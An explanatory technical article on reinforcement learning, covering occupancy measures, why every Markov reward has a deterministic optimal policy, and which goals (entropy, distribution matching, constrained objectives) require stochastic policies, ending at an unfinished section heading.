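# Stochastic optimal policies and the limits of Markov reward

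## What are Markov rewards, policies and occupancy measures?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which maximise a numerical reward. An agent that fully observes a finite environment never has to act at random to do this. Some goals require randomness, much as safe play in rock-paper-scissors requires choosing each move with probability one third. One argument is that no standard kind of reward can therefore express those goals.

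*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) states that every reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it fixes one action for each state, while for some goals no deterministic policy is optimal. Its example of such a goal is high entropy, which roughly means that the agent spreads its time as evenly as it can over everything there is to do. Both claims are correct, but whether they imply that no reward can express such goals depends on what "reward", "goal" and "express" mean, and the first two need definitions before anyone can argue about the third.

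Rock-paper-scissors is only an analogy. A player must play randomly because an opponent would exploit any pattern, but the goals in question arise for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules.

### The decision process

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has finite sets of states and actions, and time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A start distribution μ gives the probability of each state at step 0. At every step the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

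A Markov reward assigns one number, r(s,a), to each action in each state. This number does not depend on the time, the agent's history or its policy. A bonus for entering a room for the first time is not Markov unless the state records which rooms the agent has entered. A bonus for actions the agent seldom takes is not Markov either, because its size depends on the agent's policy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also let the reward depend on the state that follows the action. This doesn't change the expected totals that rewards can produce, since averaging over the possible next states gives an ordinary r(s,a) with the same expectation. They exclude rewards that depend on history, partly because Markov rewards are standard in the field and match the everyday idea that a state of affairs has some immediate worth. Their other reason is that history-dependent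 rewards are hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

The agent cares about the whole stream of rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the rate: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The value of a policy π is the expected discounted total,

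V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stochastic policy assigns each state s a probability distribution over actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. A deterministic policy is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1, so it picks one action in each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual reasons to randomise: exploration, partial observability, and games or other multi-agent settings, where others may exploit predictable behaviour. None of these reasons applies to an agent that knows its environment, sees the full state and has no opponent, so if such an agent still needs to randomise, the need must come from the goal.

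### Occupancy measures

The argument becomes much easier to inspect once one stops looking at what a policy does in each state and looks at how often it ends up doing each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy records these frequencies:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The sum is the expected number of visits to the pair (s,a), with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ makes the values d(s,a) add up to 1 over all pairs. If the process stopped after each step with probability 1−γ, d(s,a) would be the probability that the agent's last step before stopping was to take action a in state s. At γ = 0.9, such a run would last ten steps on average.

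Definitions of the occupancy measure vary slightly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) omits the factor 1−γ, so its occupancies sum to 1/(1−γ). Zahavy and colleagues keep the factor but start the discounted sum at t = 1. Read literally, that gives a total of γ. Starting at t = 0 gives the total of 1 that their constraints on d require.

Occupancies matter here because they contain everything about a policy that a Markov reward can respond to. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the derivation in three lines:

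(1−γ) V(π) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

= (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

= Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) d(s,a).

The first line moves the expectation inside the sum. The second writes each expectation as a probability-weighted sum over state-action pairs. The third swaps the two sums and collects the terms that make up d(s,a). This last step works only because r(s,a) does not vary with t, the history or the policy, so it can come out of the sum over time as a fixed coefficient.

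So the normalised value is a weighted sum of the occupancies, with the rewards as weights, which makes it linear in d. If one occupancy measure has a value of 2 and another has a value of 6, the measure halfway between them has a value of 4 in any environment.

Value is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. For example, an agent might face two doors in a row. It can open the first door or give up, and if it opens the first, it can open the second or give up. Opening the second door gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. If the agent opens the first door with probability p and the second with probability q, its normalised value at γ = 0.9 is 0.1 × 0.9 × pq = 0.09pq. The policy that opens both doors has a value of 0.09, and the policy that opens neither has a value of 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = 0.5 and a value of 0.0225, which is a quarter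 of the better policy's value. If value were linear in the action probabilities, it would be half.

Averaging their occupancies does give half, 0.045, and there is a policy with exactly that occupancy: open the first door with probability 0.5 and the second always. One can read it off d by the formula

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′),

with an arbitrary choice in states that the agent never visits. Only the policy that opens doors ever reaches the second one, so all the recorded activity there consists of opening.

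An agent could also produce the averaged occupancy by tossing a coin at the start and following one of the two policies to the end, but it would have to remember the toss. Szepesvári proves that any occupancy measure achievable with memory is also achievable without it. Given any policy, however it uses the past, we can compute its d and use the formula above to define a memoryless policy. Under both policies, the frequency of each state equals 1−γ times its starting probability, plus γ times the flow into it from all states. These equations are the same for both policies and have only one solution, so the frequencies agree. For any goal that depends only on the occupancy measure, it is therefore enough to consider policies that use only the current state.

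Searching over policies is in general a nonconvex problem, but it becomes a linear problem when expressed in terms of occupancy measures, which Belomestny and colleagues call "hidden convexity."

### The fork

The fork is a small example environment with a start state s0 and two actions, "left" and "right". Left leads to a state L and right to a state R. Both states are absorbing, meaning the agent stays there forever. The agent only makes a decision at step 0, so a policy is one number, the probability p of going left.

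The agent is in s0 only at step 0, so s0 has occupancy 1−γ. From step 1 onwards, the agent is in L with probability p and in R with probability 1−p. The weights for these steps, (1−γ)(γ + γ² + …), add up to γ, so L has occupancy γp and R has occupancy γ(1−p). At γ = 0.9 the numbers are as follows:

| State | Occupancy | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1−γ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
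| L | γp | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| R | γ(1−p) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The occupancy of s0 splits further between its two actions, 0.05 each when p = 0.5.

If L has a reward of 1 per step and everything else has a reward of 0, the normalised value is 0.9p. Other rewards change the slope and height of the line, but the value is still a straight line in p. (The two-door effect cannot arise with a single decision.) A straight line on an interval always has a maximum at one of the ends, so either p = 0 or p = 1 is optimal. This is the simplest case of the theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal.

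Now suppose the goal is to divide time evenly between L and R. One possible score is −|d(L) − d(R)|, the negative of the gap between the two occupancies. This score is 0 at p = 0.5 and −0.9 at p = 0 and p = 1, so the coin toss is the only best policy and the two deterministic policies are the worst. Entropy also peaks at p = 0.5.

### The reward hypothesis, and what counts as a goal

The fork matters because some people have claimed that rewards can capture every goal. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, made such a claim in his reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by a goal or a purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites Sutton's 2004 statement, a 2017 version by Michael Littman and the 2018 edition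 of the textbook. The wording doesn't mention Markov rewards or discount factors, which people introduce when they try to make the hypothesis precise enough to test.

A goal that requires randomness seems impossible to express as a Markov reward, because maximising a Markov reward never requires the agent to randomise. Szepesvári reaches a similar conclusion for constrained problems, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping its total under another above some threshold. One of his examples has a single state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of −1 and the second gives 0, but the agent must take the first at least half the time. The best policy takes the first action with probability one half. Always taking it meets the requirement but loses twice as much reward, and never taking it breaks the requirement.

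The natural fix is to build the requirement into the reward by adding a bonus for the first action. The right bonus in this example is 1, which exactly offsets that action's reward of −1. Both actions then give a reward of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one that never takes the first action. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If a player's opponent is certain to play uniformly, her expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so her winnings alone give her no reason to play uniformly herself. He therefore concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints. This conclusion concerns the hypothesis read as a claim that one reward suffices for any problem. He largely endorses a looser reading, which advises researchers to work on single-objective problems first.

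The verdict also depends on what counts as a goal. From here on, a goal is a score or a ranking of policies, and usually a score f(d) of their occupancy measures d. Recent technical work often takes this form. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any real-valued function of d. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) allows only concave functions, which score a mixture of two occupancies at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. The function f is linear for ordinary reward, but not for imitation of an expert scored by the squared distance between the agent's occupancies and the expert's.

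Some other definitions of a task exclude the even split. Abel and colleagues distinguish what a task is from how to convey it to an agent, and use reward only to convey it. They define the task itself as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (single runs of states and actions). They consider only deterministic policies, so the coin toss in the fork is not a candidate. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over probability distributions of histories, without reference to any particular environment, and derive the ranking of policies from those preferences. They take "well thought of" to mean that the reward must rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

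In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward to a sentence and the preference it stands for to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards can mean the same thing if they stand for the same preference. On their account, preferences over policies are one of several reasonable choices of meaning, and we have to choose one before asking whether rewards are expressive enough.

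In the fork example, every run ends in either L or R, so an even split is a property of the policy, or of the distribution of runs it produces. Someone who counts only preferences between single runs as goals therefore cannot state the even split as a goal, whereas a score on occupancy measures can express it in one line.

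## Why does every Markov reward have a deterministic optimal policy?

In the fork, value is linear in p, so an endpoint of p's range is always optimal. A similar argument applies to every finite environment, with the range of p replaced by K, the set of all occupancy measures that policies can produce. Value is linear on K, so some corner of K maximizes it, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

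### The occupancy polytope

As before, the frequency of a state is 1−γ times its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it. Written out for every state s, this is

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

These equations and the requirement that no d(s,a) is negative are the flow constraints. Adding the equations over all states shows that the total occupancy is 1, so the total needs no separate constraint.

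If each absorbing state of the fork has a single action, the occupancy of L at γ = 0.9 satisfies d(L) = 0.9 d(s0,left) + 0.9 d(L), so d(L) = 9 d(s0,left). A policy that tosses a coin at s0 has an occupancy of 0.05 on "left" and therefore 0.45 on L.

Every policy satisfies the flow constraints. The converse also holds: every solution d is the occupancy of some policy. To see this, build a policy π from d with the recovery formula, π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′). Write x(s) for the state frequency Σₐ d(s,a), and Pπ for the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under π. The flow constraints then become

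x = (1−γ) μ + γ x Pπ.

The state frequencies that π produces satisfy the same equation, so their difference from x, a vector e, satisfies e = γ e Pπ. Multiplying e by transition probabilities cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so this sum is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, e must be zero. So π visits states with the frequencies x and takes actions with the frequencies d.

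History-dependent policies also satisfy the flow constraints, so the proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* can replace any of them with a memoryless policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the same result for much more general state spaces, including continuous ones, and credits the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar.

K is thus the set of all solutions to the flow constraints, and any weighted average of its points is also in K. It is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, because finitely many linear equations and inequalities define it and the entries of its points all lie between 0 and 1. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimension of K as at most |S|(|A|−1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is the number of entries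 in d minus one equation per state. In the fork, d has four entries and there are three equations, so K is a line segment.

In the two-door environment, suppose that giving up at either door, or opening the second door, leads to a single absorbing end state. Each occupancy has five entries and must satisfy three equations, so K is two-dimensional. The four deterministic policies produce only three different occupancies, because an agent that gives up at the first door never reaches the second, so its choice there doesn't affect its occupancy. K is a triangle with these three occupancies as its corners. The first three rows below show the corners at γ = 0.9, and the last row shows a point inside the triangle.

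| Policy | Open first | Give up at first | Open second | Give up at second | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open both | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Open only the first | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Give up at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Toss a coin at each door | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.855 |

### Why the corners are deterministic

A vertex, or corner, of K is a point that is not a mixture of two other points of K. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies.

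Suppose the occupancy d of a deterministic policy were a mixture of two occupancies d₁ and d₂, both with positive weight. Occupancies are never negative, so d₁ and d₂ must be zero wherever d is zero. They can therefore be positive only at states the deterministic policy visits, and only for the action it takes there. This makes the deterministic policy a valid recovered policy for d₁ and d₂ as well as for d. A policy has only one occupancy, so all three are the same, and d is a vertex.

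For the other direction, suppose that d is not deterministic, so the agent takes two or more actions in some state that it visits. Karwowski and colleagues show how to split such an occupancy in two. In each visited state, pick one of the actions that d uses. This defines a deterministic policy with some occupancy x, and x is positive only where d is. Now subtract from d the largest multiple αx that leaves no entry negative. The number α is above 0 because d is positive wherever x is, and below 1 because d and x both add up to 1 but are not equal. The remainder, rescaled to

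y = (d − αx) / (1−α),

still satisfies the flow constraints, so it belongs to K. Then d = αx + (1−α)y is a mixture of two other points and cannot be a vertex.

The remainder y also uses at least one fewer state-action pair than d. Repeating the split therefore ends after finitely many rounds with a deterministic occupancy, so d is a mixture of deterministic occupancies. In the two-door example, the occupancy of the agent that tosses a coin at each door is one quarter "open both", one quarter "open only the first" and one half "give up at once".

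Value is linear in d, so the value of a mixture of deterministic policies is a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore, no policy, stochastic or history-dependent, can have a higher value than the best deterministic policy. A best one exists because there are at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies. With a reward of 1 for opening the second door, only "open both" has a value above zero, and the policy of two coin tosses has a quarter of that value because "open both" has a weight of one quarter in the mixture.

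*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes ordinary reward maximisation as a linear program on K, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software can solve such problems without checking every vertex.

### A second proof, from action values

Textbooks often prove the theorem without occupancy measures. Let V\*(s) be the best expected discounted total that the agent can obtain from state s, and let Q\*(s,a) be the best total if its next action is a. They satisfy

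Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′), and V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s,a).

These equations have exactly one solution, because substituting a guess for V\* into the right-hand side multiplies its largest error by at most γ. A greedy policy is deterministic because it assigns each state a single action with the highest Q\*(s,a). If several actions tie, it can use any one of them.

To check that a greedy policy is optimal, define the gap of an action as g(s,a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a). The gap is the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the best actions and positive for the others. Rearranging the first equation gives

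r(s,a) = V\*(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) − g(s,a).

Now add up the rewards along a run, weighting step t by γᵗ. In expectation, the V\* term that each step subtracts cancels the one that the next step adds, so only the first survives:

V(π) = E[ V\*(s₀) ] − E[ Σₜ γᵗ g(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is the total loss, which is never negative and is zero for a greedy policy. In the fork with a reward of 1 per step in L, V\*(L) is 10, so going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 0. Going right has a gap of 9, and an agent that goes left with probability p has a value of 9 − 9(1−p) = 9p. Multiplying by 1−γ gives the 0.9p found earlier.

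This proof also shows that one greedy policy is optimal from every start state. That is no longer true with constraints. In a two-state example by Szepesvári, the best policy stays in the left state with probability 2/3 if the agent starts there three times in four, but with probability 1 if it always starts there.

The method also requires the reward to be fixed in advance. Milosevic and Scherf note that Q-learning, which estimates Q\*, does not carry over directly to goals that are nonlinear in d.

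### All the optimal policies

The formula for V(π) implies that a policy, deterministic or stochastic, is optimal exactly when it takes only zero-gap actions in the states it visits. The optimal occupancies are therefore the points d of K where d(s,a) = 0 whenever action a has a positive gap in state s.

This set is a face of K, meaning the set of points in K where some linear function is largest. A face can be a single vertex, an edge, a larger flat side or the whole of K. If an optimal occupancy is a mixture of deterministic ones, each of these must also be optimal, because an average equals the maximum only if everything in it does. A stochastic policy can therefore be optimal only if it ties with deterministic ones or randomises only in states it never visits. In the fork, the only faces are the two ends of the segment and the segment itself, so any reward that makes the coin toss optimal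 makes every other policy optimal too.

Proposition 1 in Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a function o that gives each state s a non-empty set o(s) of "optimal actions". A set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward if and only if, for some such o, it contains exactly the policies that use only actions in o(s) in every state s. For any choice of o, a reward of 0 for actions in o(s) and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, for any Markov reward, o(s) is the set of actions with the highest Q\*(s,a).

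Their example is the task "always go in the same direction." If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then policies that mix left and right are also optimal, even though they violate the instruction.

The proposition needs a small correction because the paper defines an optimal policy as one with the highest value from the start distribution, so an agent's choices in states it never visits do not matter. Suppose giving up at the second door has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. An agent is then optimal if it opens both doors, or if it gives up at the first door, whatever it would do at the second. To include all these policies, o would have to allow both actions at both doors, but then it would also allow opening the first door and giving up at the second, which is not optimal. The proposition is correct if "optimal" means optimal from every state,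 or if every policy visits every state. The description in terms of faces needs no correction, and in this example the optimal face is the edge of the triangle between "open both" and "give up at once".

Two different occupancies, d₁ and d₂, have the same expected return only if the reward satisfies Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a)(d₁(s,a) − d₂(s,a)) = 0, and an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break this tie. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* divides the space of rewards into regions according to which occupancy is optimal. Rewards that make a non-deterministic occupancy optimal lie only on the boundaries of the regions where deterministic occupancies are optimal.

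The same paper gives an example in which the result depends heavily on how ties are broken. In its simulated network attack, a defender chooses the sizes of decoy rewards to lure an attacker away from the real target. One choice was worth 0.655 to the defender if the attacker broke ties in the defender's favour, but only about 0.25 if it broke them the other way. Another choice was worth about 0.655 either way.

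### What the proofs assume

Both proofs rely on the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions. Otherwise there may be no best policy at all. If an agent has one state and infinitely many actions, and action n has a reward of 1 − 1/n, then for any policy there is a better one.
- The agent observes the state. A greedy policy chooses separately in each state, which is impossible if two states look the same to the agent.
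- The goal is a single expected sum of rewards. Other criteria need not be linear in d, and a constraint can cut off corners of K and create new ones that are not deterministic.
- No opponent reacts to the agent's policy. The transition probabilities and rewards must stay the same whichever policy the agent adopts.
- The agent may use any policy. A rule that it must take every action with a probability of at least 5%, for example, would exclude all deterministic policies wherever there is a real choice.

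Finiteness matters mainly for whether an optimal policy exists. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) study processes that may have infinitely many states but eventually stop, with a uniform limit on how slowly they stop. They prove that, for a single bounded reward, the value of any policy is a weighted average of the values of at most two deterministic policies. The better of the two is at least as good as the original policy, so the agent gains nothing by randomising, even if no policy is optimal.

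The correspondence between vertices and deterministic policies can also hold without discounting. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) establishes it for processes that stop after a fixed number of steps, where a policy may choose differently at each step. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes it for long-run average costs, assuming that under each policy the process eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts.

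### One coin toss at the start

Every point of K is a mixture of deterministic occupancies, so an agent can produce any point of K by drawing one deterministic policy at the start, using the mixture weights as probabilities. In the two-door example, an agent could draw "open both" with probability 1/4, "open only the first" with probability 1/4, and "give up at once" with probability 1/2. It would have the same occupancy as an agent that tosses a coin at each door.

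The number of policies the agent has to choose between depends on where the occupancy lies in K. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that if the smallest face containing the occupancy has dimension p, p + 1 deterministic policies are enough. For example, a point on an edge needs two, and a point inside the triangle needs three.

Their converse claim, that a mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies always lies in a face of dimension p or less, is false in general. Suppose an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, chooses once between two actions, and then stops. K is a square whose centre is the midpoint of two opposite corners, so mixing two deterministic policies produces it. But the smallest face that contains the centre is the whole square, which has dimension two.

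Randomising once and randomising at every step can produce the same occupancy but different behaviour. In an environment with one state and two actions, suppose one agent tosses a coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever, while another tosses a new coin at each step. Both have an occupancy of 0.5 for each action, so they get the same value under any Markov reward or any other score of d. Yet each of the first agent's runs contains only one action, while the second agent's runs almost always contain both. An agent with an occupancy in the interior of K therefore need not randomise at each step, and some deterministic policies that vary with time also reach such occupancies.

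## Which goals have only stochastic optimal policies?

A Markov reward always has a deterministic optimal policy because value is linear on K. A goal that scores occupancy measures nonlinearly may have no deterministic optimal policy. Whether a goal requires randomness depends on both the shape of the score and the environment, so the same goal can require it in some environments but not others.

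### Planes, domes and bowls

If K is a polygon lying flat, the score f(d) can be drawn as the height of a surface above each point d. A Markov reward gives a tilted plane, which is always highest over some corner. A concave score gives a dome, which never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

When the top of a dome lies over the middle of the polygon and no corner is equally high, only stochastic policies are optimal.

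A concave score can also have its maximum at a corner. In the fork at γ = 0.9, L has an occupancy of 0.9p. The score −(d(L) − 0.45)² is highest at p = 0.5, while −(d(L) − 0.9)² is highest at p = 1. Both scores are concave, but only the first requires a stochastic policy.

For a smooth concave score, checking the corners is enough to tell whether any deterministic policy is optimal. A corner is optimal if the score has no positive slope from it towards any other corner, because the slope of a concave function never rises along a straight line. If every corner has a positive slope towards some other corner, no deterministic policy is optimal. A strictly concave score has exactly one optimal occupancy, so a deterministic policy and a stochastic policy with different occupancies can't both be optimal.

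Some nonlinear scores never require randomness. A convex score is shaped like a bowl, so over a polygon it is highest at a corner, as a linear score is. Some measures of diversity are convex. Milosevic and Scherf train two policies to behave differently, and measure the difference by the mutual information between a policy's label (first or second) and the states it visits. In the fork, a deterministic pair achieves the maximum, 0.624, when one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. If both toss a coin, the value is 0. In their own 5×5 grid environment, the pair must also stay close to an initial policy, and such a limit can make randomness necessary again.

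### Even coverage

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. With natural logarithms, it is

H(d) = −Σ d ln d,

where the sum runs over states or over state-action pairs, and an entry of zero contributes nothing. In the fork, the start state always has an occupancy of 0.1, so the agent can only choose how to divide the remaining 0.9. The table gives both kinds of entropy, assuming that L and R have one action each.

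| Probability of going left | Entropy over states | Entropy over state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.375 | 0.381 |
| 0.9 | 0.618 | 0.650 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 | 1.018 |

The coin toss is the only optimal policy in both columns. Its state entropy is below ln 3 ≈ 1.099, the value for three equally frequent states, because no policy can change the occupancy of the start state.

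A policy that goes right 1% of the time already gets 8% of the available gain, because the slope of −x ln x is −ln x − 1, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. If a policy never takes an action it could reach, its occupancy can be mixed with a small weight ε of another occupancy that includes that action. The new entry adds an amount proportional to ε ln(1/ε), while any losses in the other entries are at most proportional to ε. For small enough ε the gain is larger, so the original policy was not optimal.

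The occupancy with the highest entropy over state-action pairs gives some weight to every pair the agent can reach, so the best policy must randomise in every reachable state with two or more actions. Zahavy and colleagues define entropy over state-action pairs, so their example of a goal with no deterministic optimum works in every environment with such a state.

Maximizing entropy over states requires a stochastic policy less often than maximizing entropy over state-action pairs, because state entropy is strictly concave only in the state frequencies, and many occupancy measures can have the same state frequencies. In an environment with one state and two actions, the state entropy is 0 whatever the agent does, so always taking the first action is optimal. The entropy over state-action pairs is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 if the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2, and 0 for either deterministic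 policy. Even when actions change the state, a deterministic policy that loops through the states can sometimes visit them equally often.

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) propose state entropy as a goal for an agent that has no reward and should learn to move around its environment. They prove that this entropy is concave in the state frequencies but not in the policy's action probabilities. In their six-state example, averaging the action probabilities of two policies gives a policy whose state entropy is lower than the average of the two original entropies. Their algorithm avoids this problem by building a mixture of policies. At each step, it computes a reward from the current mixture and adds a policy that is approximately optimal for that reward.

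The proof for such an algorithm needs bounded rewards, but the slope at zero is infinite. Hazan and colleagues therefore replace ln d with ln(d + σ) for a small positive σ, which reduces the slope at zero to −ln σ, or about 4.6 if σ = 0.01. With this smoothed score, an agent might do best never to visit a state if visiting it would make the other frequencies too uneven.

Both measures concern where the agent goes over time. They differ from the entropy of its action choices within each state, which many training methods add to an ordinary reward.

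### Matching a target distribution

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, and the goal is to take the first action 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The occupancies are simply the action probabilities. One common way to score the mismatch between an occupancy d and a target q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(d‖q) = Σ d ln(d/q),

which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The order of d and q matters, so the table gives both versions, along with the squared distance.

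| Probability of first action | KL(d‖q) | KL(q‖d) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.357 | infinite | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.204 | infinite | 0.98 |

All three measures have the same unique optimum, which is stochastic, but they differ in how poorly they score the deterministic policies. KL(q‖d) is infinite whenever the policy never does something that the target includes. Hazan and colleagues consider both orders of the KL divergence, and note that with a uniform target, KL(q‖d) may push the agent harder towards even coverage than entropy does.

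Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, apply the same idea to states. They choose a target distribution over states and train a policy to match it. A roboticist could, for example, give dangerous states a low target frequency. Their setting has episodes of fixed length without discounting, but the algebra is the same:

−KL(d‖q) = Σ d ln q + H(d).

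The first term on the right is linear in d, so it is the value of an ordinary Markov reward, ln q. In the 70/30 example, this reward is −0.357 for the first action and −1.204 for the second. An agent that maximised it alone would always take the first action. Lee and colleagues point out that maximising the first term alone leads to the target's most frequent state rather than to the target itself. The entropy term lowers the first action's probability from 1 to 0.7.

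Lee and colleagues also criticise an older family of exploration methods, which reward an agent for reaching states that its predictive model gets wrong. In each round, such a method solves a decision process with a fixed reward, which always has a deterministic solution. They conclude that these methods cannot converge to a single exploratory policy. This goes too far, since a deterministic policy can explore well if it loops through the whole environment. Their stronger objection is that in a deterministic environment, the model eventually predicts everything correctly, so the exploration reward falls to zero and no longer affects the policy.

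Imitation is another form of matching, with the expert's occupancy as the target. If the expert is deterministic, the target is a corner of K, and an agent can match it exactly by copying the expert, without randomising. If the data come from several experts, matching their average occupancy can require randomising even when each expert is deterministic. Suppose one expert in the fork always goes left and another always goes right. Their average occupancy is 0.45 on each of L and R, and only a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability matches it.

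Sometimes no policy can match the target, and the best policy is the one that comes closest. In the fork, if the target is to spend all the time in L, no policy can match it, because the agent always starts in s0. Always going left has a squared distance of 0.02 from this target, compared with 0.515 for the coin toss, so a deterministic policy is best. No policy can match a target of one third on each state either, but there the coin toss comes closest.

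### Constraints on averages

Randomness can also be necessary when every part of the goal is linear. This happens in constrained Markov decision processes, because a constraint can add new corners to K that correspond to stochastic policies. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the basic reference on these processes.

The two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has a left state, where the agent can stay or move right, and a right state, where it can only stay. There is a main reward and a second reward whose expected total must be at least 0. Both rewards are 0 for staying in the left state and 1 for staying in the right state. Moving right gives 1 under the main reward but −1 under the second. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

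Suppose the agent starts in the left state with probability 0.8, and let p now be the probability that it stays there. The expected total is 0.8(1−p) + 0.2 for the main reward and 0.2 − 0.8(1−p) for the other, so p must be at least 0.75 to satisfy the constraint.

| Probability of staying | Main reward | Constrained reward | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
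| 0 | 1 | −0.6 | No |

The best allowed policy stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4, twice as much as the only allowed deterministic policy. In this example, K is a line segment whose ends are "always stay" and "always move". The constraint cuts off the part near "always move", which leaves a new end at p = 0.75.

The factor of two holds whenever the agent starts on the left with a probability β above 0.5, not just when β is 0.8. The best allowed policy earns 2(1−β), and the deterministic one earns 1−β. If β is only just above 0.5, they earn almost 1 and almost 0.5, and the loss is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst policies in the environment. If β is 0.5 or less, always moving right satisfies the constraint, and a deterministic policy is optimal again.

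With n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. The bound follows from counting the positive entries in d. A corner of the remaining set has at most one positive entry for each of the |S| flow equations and n constraints, so at most |S| + n in total. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most n extra actions. States that the agent never visits drop out of the count, together with their equations. With a thousand states and one constraint, the agent therefore never needs to randomise in more than one state.

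Someone might still prefer a deterministic policy, for example to avoid a self-driving car that changes lanes at random (McMahan, 2024, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). Szepesvári mentions the difficulty of explaining to customers why a die decides what they see on a website. Linear programming finds the best stochastic policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

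Szepesvári proved that even finding an allowed deterministic policy can be this hard, starting from the classic puzzle of whether a round trip along given one-way roads can visit each of N towns exactly once. Suppose an agent starts in one town and receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves that town. A deterministic policy that returns every m steps has a total discounted reward of 1/(1−γᵐ). Two constraints can force this total to equal 1/(1−γᴺ), so that a deterministic policy is allowed only if it solves the puzzle. A stochastic policy may reach the same total without solving the puzzle, by mixing shorter loops with routes that never return.

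McMahan gives an algorithm that finds a deterministic policy close to the best deterministic one, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The policies may depend on the agent's history.

This assumes that the constraint applies to an average over runs. In the two-state example, a run in which the agent moves right has a constrained reward of −1, and the policy is acceptable only because other runs offset it. If every run had to keep its total constrained reward within a fixed limit over a finite number of steps, randomness would be unnecessary. One could add the total so far to the state and forbid any action that might lead to a violation. The result is an ordinary decision process with a single reward, which has a deterministic optimal policy.

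### Worst cases and fairness

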